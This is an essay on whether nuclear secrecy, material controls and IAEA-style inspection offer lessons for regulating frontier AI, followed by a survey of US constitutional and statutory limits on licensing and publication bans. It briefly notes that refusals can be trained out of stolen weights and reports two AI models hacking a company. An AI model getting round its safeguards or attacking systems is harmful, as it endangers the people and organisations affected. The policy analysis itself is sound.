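Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In February 1939 he began asking colleagues to keep their work on fission out of the journals, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Most American and British physicists in the field were willing to try a compromise in which they would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made each discovery, but ask the journals to delay printing them.

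The plan failed that year because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not join it. In April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. German physicists wrote to their government about the possibilities of fission the same month.

The second attempt went better. A US government committee on uranium showed no interest in controlling information, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. In June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began reviewing fission papers before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised that journals would eventually print them with their original dates. The United States was still at peace, and no law required any of this.

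Quist thinks the most important paper the scientists withheld was probably one measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The measurement showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite would make an excellent moderator. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. This is the best evidence that withholding a single result can set a rival back. Even so, the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle suspected that impurities had spoiled the German measurement, and in 1942 the German army decided for broader reasons not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. Publishing the American paper might therefore have improved Germany's reactor research without giving it a weapon.

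Another withheld paper, by Louis Turner of Princeton, explained how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for bombs, now called plutonium. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had much the same idea in Germany that summer. The censorship itself also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer carried work on fission, guessed the reason, and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing on one topic might give its competitors a similar hint.

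### Wartime secrecy and the Smyth Report

Civilian scientists introduced the strict secrecy that people now associate with the army's Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. In 1940 the government's new defence research committee ruled that people would receive only the classified information their own task required, partly to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, then applied the rule with unusual severity.

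The rule slowed the work at least once. Quist also repeats an allegation that it nearly caused an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A closed AI developer could have the same problem if its safety testers weren't allowed to know how their colleagues had trained the model.

Two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves wanted rules for what it could contain. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, reproduces them. Each piece of information had to pass three tests:

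- it was important for understanding the project, or of real scientific interest and use to American scientists;
- competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from public knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on producing bombs, or 15 scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

The last test would be useful to an AI regulator, because hiding something that a small group could soon find for itself achieves little. It would also let much AI research through, since about half of the innovations that Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100s.

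That November, Groves asked a group of senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, to propose a policy for releasing the rest. They didn't believe that concealing scientific information could strengthen the country in the long run. They thought secrecy might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would leave the United States badly weakened perhaps 20 years later. In August 1946 the project's four senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

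### Secret from birth

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and in early 1946 news of Soviet spying made them more cautious. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law that August, instead created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Information left the category only when a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, decided that publishing it would not harm national security.

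Restricted Data is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas ordinary information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be. The government has also maintained that the category covers the work of private citizens. On this reading, a physicist with no government connections could be forbidden to share their own ideas about bomb design.

The government has rarely had to enforce the doctrine against private citizens. In 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 the government sued two publishers, *The Progressive* and a student publishing company in Berkeley, to stop them from printing information about weapon design. According to a report by the House Committee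 on Government Operations, both suits became pointless when a third party published similar sensitive material. In 2001 the energy secretary ruled that a privately developed laser process for separating isotopes was Restricted Data, the first such ruling under regulations from 1998.

A born-secret law for AI might cover all data on training models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The government could then control Halden's research without a contract, and companies could no longer choose whether to publish their methods or keep them secret. But McMahon's problem would be worse. Nuclear physicists could discuss how a nucleus behaves without explaining how to build a uranium plant, whereas a paper on a better training method often includes everything a programmer needs to use it. The hospital engineer with the improved X-ray procedure might also break the law without realising that the procedure worked on language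 models.

### Letting companies in

By the early 1950s American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but the 1946 Act prevented them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private firms to own and operate reactors under licence. It kept Restricted Data secret from the moment it was created but made it easier to release, since the commission now had to find only that publication posed no "undue risk". It also supported foreign reactor programmes, relying on safeguards to stop countries from diverting material to weapons, whereas the 1946 Act had treated help with reactors as help with bombs.

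From 1955 companies could apply for permits to use Restricted Data in civilian work, provided they followed the commission's security rules. This is probably the closest precedent for licensed closed development. Private firms competed to sell a technology that was still partly secret, and the state decided who could take part. But the nuclear secrets originated with the government, which could attach conditions to sharing them, while in AI the government is asking companies to reveal theirs.

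The commission eventually had to deal with companies that had secrets of their own. In 1960 several American firms wanted to develop gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the form that can fuel a bomb. The commission feared that centrifuges could produce bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. But private companies in western Europe had done much of the recent work, and shutting American firms out would have put them at a disadvantage. The commission therefore issued permits with security rules that applied even to companies that used none of the government's data. Richard Hewlett, a government historian, describes the episode in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations published with its report.

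By 1964 the commission's own contractors were far ahead of the private companies, and its staff proposed to cut off the companies' access to government research. The following year, a Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had given the commission power over purely private data, but nobody tested the point in court. The commission later asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research altogether, and they complied. This history is relevant to AI developers because the state moved quickly from permitting private research to prohibiting it once it no longer needed the permit holders.

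In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because it had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its regulatory functions went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commerce Department, which both promotes and restricts American exports, would have a similar conflict if it licensed frontier AI.

### Controlling the material

The American system relied on control of nuclear material as well as secrecy. Until 1964 the government owned all the fissile material in the country, meaning the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and leased it to companies. Operators needed a licence for the material and had to account for it by weight. Even so, in 1965 inspectors found that the operators of a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not explain the loss of more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs.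 Investigators never established whether it had ended up in pipes and waste or somebody had taken it.

American nuclear power stations also have resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, usually at least two at each site. They mainly check safety and can go almost anywhere in the plant without an escort. They normally move on after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. A resident inspector at Halden's data centre could do the same job, but would need to understand training runs well enough to notice a suspicious one.

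In 1946 the United States proposed the first plan for international control of nuclear research, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues for one explanation, that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

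Governments settled for inspection instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections. In return, members may develop nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear states have promised to work towards disarmament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses this combination of legal promises and independent inspection as a model for controlling AI chips.

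Inspectors start from each country's declaration of how much nuclear material it has and where. They weigh and sample the material, put tamper-evident seals on containers, and leave cameras running between visits. The 2025 figures below come from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), and the number of sites is the IAEA's figure for 2024.

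| Safeguards | Number |
|---|---|
| Countries where inspectors carried out checks | 191 |
| Nuclear facilities and other locations | More than 1,300 |
| Verifications in the field | Nearly 3,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | Nearly 1,400 |
| Seals verified | More than 24,000 |
| Samples collected | Nearly 1,000 |

Nuclear verification takes a lot of staff time. In 2023 the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications, or about four and a half days on each.

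These checks are good at showing whether declared material is still where it should be, but finding material that a country has never declared is much harder. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Even with the protocol, the agency often cannot rule out secret activity. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements. In another 92 it could conclude this only for declared material, and in 15, most with little or no nuclear material, it drew no conclusion.

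Inspectors also depend on the host government's consent. North Korea expelled them in 2009. Outsiders then had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic readings, and lost the unbroken record that seals and cameras provide, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*. Inspectors have been unable to fully monitor Iran's programme since 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program*. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026).

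A gap in inspections could matter sooner at a data centre than at a nuclear site. The IAEA aims to detect, within about a month, the theft or diversion of material that is nearly ready for a bomb. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days.

### How well did the controls work?

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that there have been no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group or other non-state organisation acquiring a nuclear weapon.

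The controls were only part of the reason so few countries built nuclear weapons. Most countries never seriously tried. West Germany and Japan could have built them but relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Nobody can know how many more countries would have gone ahead without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The failures are easier to trace. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium weapon in 1945. The Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Groves had expected them to need as long as 20 years, but Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, had predicted in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four.

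Helping other countries with civilian nuclear technology could also help them make nuclear explosives. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The worst leak began in a private company. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges. He took designs and supplier lists back to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment programme. He later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It operated for well over a decade before American and British intelligence exposed it in 2003, partly by intercepting a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

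### How much was owed to secrecy?

Designing the atomic bomb was difficult, but making the uranium-235 and plutonium for it was a far larger job. About 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced them, and about 4% went on Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed.

The Soviet programme confirms this. Soviet scientists had a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but they needed uranium, a working production reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium before they could test their copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the programme one or two years. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific leader, thought that uranium the Soviets had seized in Germany saved about a year. On these estimates, the seized uranium saved nearly as much time as the espionage.

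The Nth Country Experiment tested design secrecy more directly. In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb using only published information. Three took part, though not all for the whole time. To test an idea, they described an experiment on paper, and experienced weapons designers told them what the result would have been. They rejected the simplest kind of uranium bomb as too easy and chose a plutonium weapon like the one dropped on Nagasaki. After about two and a half years they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work.

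The experiment assumed that the fictional country already had the plutonium, and the physicists didn't have to build anything. The result shows that by the mid-1960s secrecy about basic bomb design was no longer much of an obstacle to anyone with competent physicists. It doesn't show that wartime secrecy was pointless, because much of what the physicists read had been secret 20 years earlier.

Libya's experience was the reverse of this experiment. It bought centrifuges, parts and a weapon design from Khan's network, but when it gave up the programme in 2003 it was still far from producing enough uranium for a bomb. It lacked engineers who could make thousands of delicate machines work together, and the papers it had bought could not replace them.

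Secrecy worked better for the hydrogen bomb. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 but did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968, partly because its scientists struggled to find the central design idea. China took under three years to make the same step. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) points out that the Soviets had independently recognised that such a weapon might be feasible. Keeping a design idea secret can delay a capable country for years, but the length of the delay depends on whether its scientists happen to have the right idea themselves.

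Keeping the methods for producing fissile material secret was probably more valuable than keeping bomb designs secret. Khan did more damage with centrifuge drawings than the Livermore physicists could have with their design, because producing the material is harder than designing the bomb. But secrecy and the scarcity of material together slowed weapons programs, and each delay gave governments time to negotiate treaties, set up inspections or persuade a country to stop.

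### Are chips like fissile material?

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. The first comparison is appealing because both chips and fissile material are physical, both are dangerous only in large quantities, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and few. Chipmaking machines correspond to centrifuges, and the MIRI draft's stricter rules for chipmaking machines make good sense given how A. Q. Khan spread centrifuge technology.

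Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material, however. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and enrichment plants shed microscopic particles that stay on walls and equipment. In 2003 IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in Iran with cloths and found traces of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. The particles had come mostly from second-hand Pakistani equipment. A chip gives off heat like any other electronic device, and once its owner has cleared its memory, nothing on it shows which models it was used to train.

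Chips also differ from plutonium in how long they remain useful. A hidden cluster can train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. But most AI chips are obsolete within a decade, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A government that lost track of some chips would therefore have a serious problem for a few years, rather than permanently, as it would with lost plutonium.

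The number of items to track may not be a major obstacle. The IAEA counts material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount a country would need for its first bomb (eight kilograms for plutonium). In 2022 it had 230,754 significant quantities under safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, although much of this material was in spent fuel and would have needed difficult processing before anyone could use it. A comparable unit for AI might be the 3,200 H100s that can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents would make up about 4,700 such units, so by this measure an inspectorate for frontier AI would have much less to track than the IAEA does.

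Ownership is a bigger difference. In 1946 the American nuclear industry was a government project, so Congress could give the state a monopoly on fissile material without taking much from anyone. Private companies already own most of the chips that matter for AI, and many of these companies also use the chips for other things. A government could copy the old leasing system by buying new frontier chips and renting them to licensed developers, but it would first have to outbid or expropriate some of the richest companies in the world.

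### Are algorithms like nuclear science?

The point the reviewers made to Groves about the facts of nature also applies to training methods. Other people can discover them independently, as they did with plutonium and public-key cryptography. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose work Hatz reviews, argues from the history of Soviet espionage that even if AI companies had security as strict as that at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. A developer that counted on a long lead to finish its safety research would probably not get one.

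Nuclear ideas were also much harder to test than AI training methods are. In 1940, a physicist needed tonnes of pure graphite and uranium to test whether a chain reaction would work.

The most important difference is how far better knowledge can reduce the need for physical inputs. Even the best bomb design is harmless without fissile material. Better designs can reduce the amount needed, but physics sets a minimum, and the IAEA has used a figure of eight kilograms of plutonium per bomb for decades. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a model, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum.

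Centrifuges are therefore a closer parallel to algorithmic progress than bomb designs are. They enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older gaseous diffusion plants used, and they made secret plants practical, as the commission had feared. Centrifuges took roughly three decades to move from the laboratory into widespread use. If the compute required for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it falls fiftyfold in about three and a half years.

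### Are weights like finished weapons?

The comparison is weakest for model weights. A thief can make unlimited copies of stolen weights, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. Stealing a warhead yields only one weapon, and its owner knows it has gone. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the rare materials and complex infrastructure that fission requires with how easily models spread once their weights are released. Sastry and colleagues, who otherwise favour borrowing from nuclear controls, accept that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

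Since the 1960s the United States has also fitted many of its nuclear warheads with locks that prevent anyone from arming them without a code. A model's refusal to help with dangerous requests provides similar protection only while the developer controls the computer running the model. Someone with the weights can train the refusals away, usually with a small fraction of the compute used to train the model.

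In other respects, weights are less dangerous than warheads. A warhead has one use, whereas people use the same model to write software, translate letters and diagnose diseases. A thief also needs chips to run a stolen model, and a criminal who gets a recipe for a virus from it still has to make the virus. The law can therefore make it a crime simply to possess a warhead, but it would be hard to justify doing the same for every copy of a capable model.

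Civilian nuclear power is a better comparison for closed AI than nuclear weapons are. Millions of people use electricity from reactors without handling the fuel, much as a closed developer's customers receive answers without seeing the weights. The comparison fails for distillation, in which a new model is trained on an existing model's answers, because nobody can learn to build a reactor by studying the electricity it produces.

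### Where is the dangerous line?

Nuclear regulators can measure how close a plant is to making bomb material. Most power stations use uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, the IAEA counts anything above 20% as highly enriched, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. Inspectors can check these figures with instruments, and the percentages mean the same thing in every country. But a plant that has enriched uranium to 20% has already done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, so a government can lawfully come very close to a bomb and then stop.

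Inspectors can also measure training compute, but it is only a rough guide to danger, and there is no particular jump in danger at 10²⁶ FLOP. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Several studies in Hatz's review contrast this disagreement with 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima left no doubt about what the new weapon could do.

### What supporters and critics make of it

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that they often use that history for purposes other than copying its institutions, such as borrowing its vocabulary or studying its failures. Many of the researchers who discuss an IAEA for AI doubt that one would work, because software changes quickly and private companies play such a large part in AI. Baker, in one of the reviewed studies, is more hopeful, and argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might become no harder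 than the problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments concentrate on chips and develop verification methods early enough.

Supporters of the comparison can argue that nuclear controls did a great deal of good despite many failures. Spies stole the bomb's design, a metallurgist stole centrifuge designs, and inspectors missed Iraq's programme, yet nine countries have nuclear weapons instead of 25. Their case doesn't require chips to be exactly like uranium, but frontier training does now depend on an industrial process about as conspicuous as uranium enrichment was in the 1940s. If chip controls could keep the most capable models in a few hands for even five years, governments and companies would have time to prepare defences and write better rules.

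Critics can accept this history and still argue that controls on AI would not last as long. Nuclear controls lasted because a bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1945, so a country that was delayed still faced nearly the same obstacles later. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, the number of H100s needed to match a licensed run within a year would fall from 3,200 to about 40 in four years. Inspectors would then have to look for equipment that fits in a few server racks, and anyone who obtained stolen or published weights could skip training altogether.

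Critics of the nuclear comparison are right that it fails for any particular capability, such as a model's ability to help make a virus. Chip controls can delay the spread of that capability, but they cannot contain it for decades as material controls did with the bomb. Supporters have a better case if the aim is only to supervise frontier developers. A regulator could then borrow a lot from nuclear licensing, including resident inspectors, material accounts and seals. The born-secret doctrine, which treats nuclear weapons information as classified from the moment it is created, would be a poor rule to copy, because nuclear secrecy worked best when a country that learned the secret still had to build an enrichment plant like Oak Ridge's.

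## Would these controls be lawful in the United States?

Congress could regulate AI chips much as it regulates other strategic goods. Requiring a licence to train models would take a new statute and careful procedures. A ban on publishing research would be hard to defend under the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. American courts have almost never let the government stop a publication in advance.

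### Chips and compensation

The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade with other countries and among the states. Nearly every AI chip in the United States has crossed a border, and data centres rent chips to customers nationwide, so a national register would be an ordinary use of this power. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress go much further and forbid patients to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use.

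A developer might argue that limiting chips also limits speech, because chatbots produce text, and could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. But a chip rule that treated weather forecasters and chatbot companies alike would be hard to challenge on this ground, and Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment does not cover hardware at all.

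The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Two Supreme Court cases about mines suggest how this would apply to chips. In 1951 the Court made the government compensate the owner of a coal mine that it had seized and operated to prevent a strike. Seizing Halden's chips would resemble that case. At the price MIRI assumed in 2025, about $31,000 per H100, the government would owe roughly $3.1 billion for all 100,000. In 1958 the Court considered gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War to free their workers for more useful mining. It held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had never taken over the mines. An order to switch off the chips would resemble that closure, though the owner could still argue that the rule destroyed an investment it had reasonably made.

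Trade secrets are also property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide company compensation for disclosing data that it had promised to keep confidential. A regulator that passed Halden's training methods to another developer might have to pay Halden for them, unless Halden had legal notice of this possibility before submitting them.

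### Who could create a licence?

No agency now has clear power to license the training or release of frontier models. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal, because the Clean Air Act's phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not clearly allow it. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is a major question, and they conclude that Congress must pass a law that plainly covers the powers an agency would use, such as blocking the release of weights.

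Some older statutes could support parts of the regime. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from a legal research institute, surveys them but concludes that they could not support a complete system.

| Statute | What the government might do with it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand reports on training runs; steer scarce chips to approved developers | Contains no express power to ban training or release |
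| Export control law | License exports of chips, software and technical help | Does not reach sales between Americans at home, and generally exempts published software |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency | Needs a foreign threat and exempts most "informational materials" |
| Atomic Energy Act | Suppress nuclear weapons information | Covers no other danger |

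The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is the most flexible of these. President Biden used its information-gathering section in 2023 to make developers report on large training runs and safety tests. Another section lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. LawAI suggests that officials could in theory reserve chips for companies that met licensing conditions, but no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so any use now depends on a later extension.

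Opponents of Biden's order argued that the Act exists to increase production and cannot be used to restrict it. LawAI considers that argument legally dubious. Mark and Scher find it more persuasive, and point out that weights, unlike chips, can hardly count as a scarce material when anyone can copy them. A court could accept LawAI's view on reporting and still rule that the Act does not authorize a licensing system, because requiring a company to report its activities is a much smaller step than forbidding them.

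The Commerce Department could try to narrow the export exemption for published software. It wrote the exemption itself, and in 2020 it excluded certain files for 3D-printed guns. Excluding model weights in the same way would not require a new statute, but the First Amendment problem would remain.

### Slow rules and fair hearings

Once Congress had created a licence, the agency would have to write detailed rules. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a significant proposal. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. With a 60-day comment period, these steps could take 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would halve in those 240 days.

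The agency would also need the budget office to approve its forms. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires this approval for any set of identical questions that an agency puts to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher estimate that the process takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days when the budget office's 60-day review is included.

Congress could exempt the agency from most of these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend. Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause", and a 2012 government audit found that they issued about a third of rules without advance notice. But courts can block a rule if officials use this exception improperly, which is partly why a federal judge blocked the mask mandate on public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency would also still have to justify any rule it issued quickly. If it moved the threshold from 10²⁶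 to 10²⁵ FLOP without explaining why, a court could strike the change down as arbitrary.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process would protect companies from unfair decisions about their licences. To rely on it, a company must show that it has a legitimate claim to the licence. Halden's claim would be weak before it received a licence, but strong once it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in reliance on one. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971) the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. Similarly, an AI regulator would normally have to give Halden a hearing before suspending its licence.

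The government can act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize and destroy food they considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing. A regulator could probably halt a dangerous training run on the same basis. Mark and Scher also advise issuing licences that expire unless renewed, so that no company acquires an indefinite right to train models. This would help the regulator, but a developer would have to plan a multi-year data centre around a permit that might last only a year or two.

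### When can the government stop a publication?

*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) is the leading case on prior restraint. Jay Near published a Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters, often in viciously antisemitic terms. A judge shut it down under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four, reasoning that officials could sue Near for defamation after he published, but the state could not stop him from publishing. The Court left room for rare exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

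Forty years later, in June 1971, the Nixon administration tried to use an exception of this kind when it went to court to stop *The New York Times* from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the government, six to three, in a short unsigned opinion that said the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. The test lawyers usually quote comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, who asked whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Only one other justice joined that opinion, though Mark and Scher treat its test as the Court's own standard. The papers were already classified when the *Times* got them, so classification alone was not enough to stop a newspaper from publishing.

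### The Progressive case

The government had more success in 1979, though only for six months. *The Progressive*, a left-leaning magazine in Wisconsin, had asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to investigate secrecy in the hydrogen bomb programme. Morland, who had taken only a few science courses at university, spent half a year reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing officials, then wrote an article explaining how he thought the bomb worked. One of the magazine's outside reviewers passed the draft to a political scientist at MIT, who gave it to the Energy Department. The editors later sent the department their final version and asked officials to check its accuracy.

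The government sued on 8 March under the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows injunctions; no such statute had applied in the Pentagon Papers case. Government lawyers accepted that much of Morland's information was public but argued that nobody had put these concepts together in print before. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, while an article wrongly delayed could still appear later.

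Several disclosures then undermined the case for secrecy. Researchers found a revealing weapons report that the government had declassified by mistake. DeVolpi and colleagues, four physicists who gave evidence against the government's position, complained that readers could not have known Morland was largely right until official affidavits confirmed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had run a design-your-own-H-bomb contest, described his own design in a letter to a senator. A small Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case before the appeals court, which had just heard arguments, could rule. Warren's injunction remains the main precedent for restraining publication of privately developed technical information, but no other court has to follow it.

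Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing a classification scheme for AI research would be a classic prior restraint and would have to meet the strictest test. In 2025 they thought the government lacked the necessary evidence, because AI had not yet shown anything like the destructive power of a nuclear weapon. Two OpenAI models have since hacked another company, but that doesn't link any particular research paper to a disaster. Someone who reads a paper on cheaper training must still find the chips, train a model and misuse it, so a judge could hardly call the harm direct or immediate. The government would have a stronger case for blocking publication of the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret in 2026. If attacks based on them work against systems in daily use, publishing them would be fairly close to printing the troopship's sailing date.

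The government could try to secure secrecy through agreements instead. In 1972 it obtained an injunction against Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who wanted to publish a book about the agency, because he had signed a promise to keep its secrets. Halden's employees could sign something similar as a condition of the company's licence. But Marchetti made his promise in return for access to the government's secrets, while Halden's engineers would have to hide their own ideas to be allowed to work. Courts are suspicious when the government requires people to give up a constitutional right to get a permit.

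### Does the Atomic Energy Act already cover some models?

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that the Act may already apply to AI. If a model explains how to build a nuclear weapon, its answer could be Restricted Data even if it used only public sources, since the government made the same claim about Morland's article. Only the answer might be secret if the model is closed and has a reliable filter, but they suggest that the weights of an open-weight model could be secret from the moment training put the information into them. Publishing those weights could then be a crime, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop it.

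The Act punishes people who share such data intending to injure the United States or having reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors could use developers' own warnings about weapons risks to show that the developers had reason to believe this. That seems the weakest step in their argument, because a company can predict that models may become dangerous without knowing that a particular model contains a bomb design. Their theory also depends on applying the born-secret doctrine to private work, which no appeals court has approved. Even if the courts accepted the theory, the Act would not cover training methods or a model that could help someone make a virus or break into a bank.

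### Is code speech?

Research papers are clearly speech, but courts have disagreed about computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department required a licence before he could publish it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to one another. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government let Bernstein publish and the rehearing never took place. Courts still cite the opinion, although it has no legal force.

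In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects all source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also operates machines, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit applied the same test to a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It agreed that programmers could communicate through code, including object code, the machine-readable version, but upheld the ban because Congress was targeting what the program did.

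A fourth appeals court has now disagreed with *Junger*. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printed guns, challenged a New Jersey law against sharing them with unlicensed people. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. To decide whether code is covered, a court must look at the kind of code, who is using it to communicate with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because its complaint didn't give enough of these details.

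In August the company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict with *Junger* (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The Court has told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). If the justices take the case, their decision could determine whether a ban on publishing training code has to pass any First Amendment test.

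### Are weights speech?

Based on these cases, Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects training and inference algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages, discuss them and teach them to students. They think it probably does not protect weights, which nobody writes or reads number by number. They compare weights to object code, and say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in Bernstein's case. But as Krause correctly notes, the court expressed no view on object code because it had no evidence about how people used it, so less precedent supports Mark and Scher's view than they suggest.

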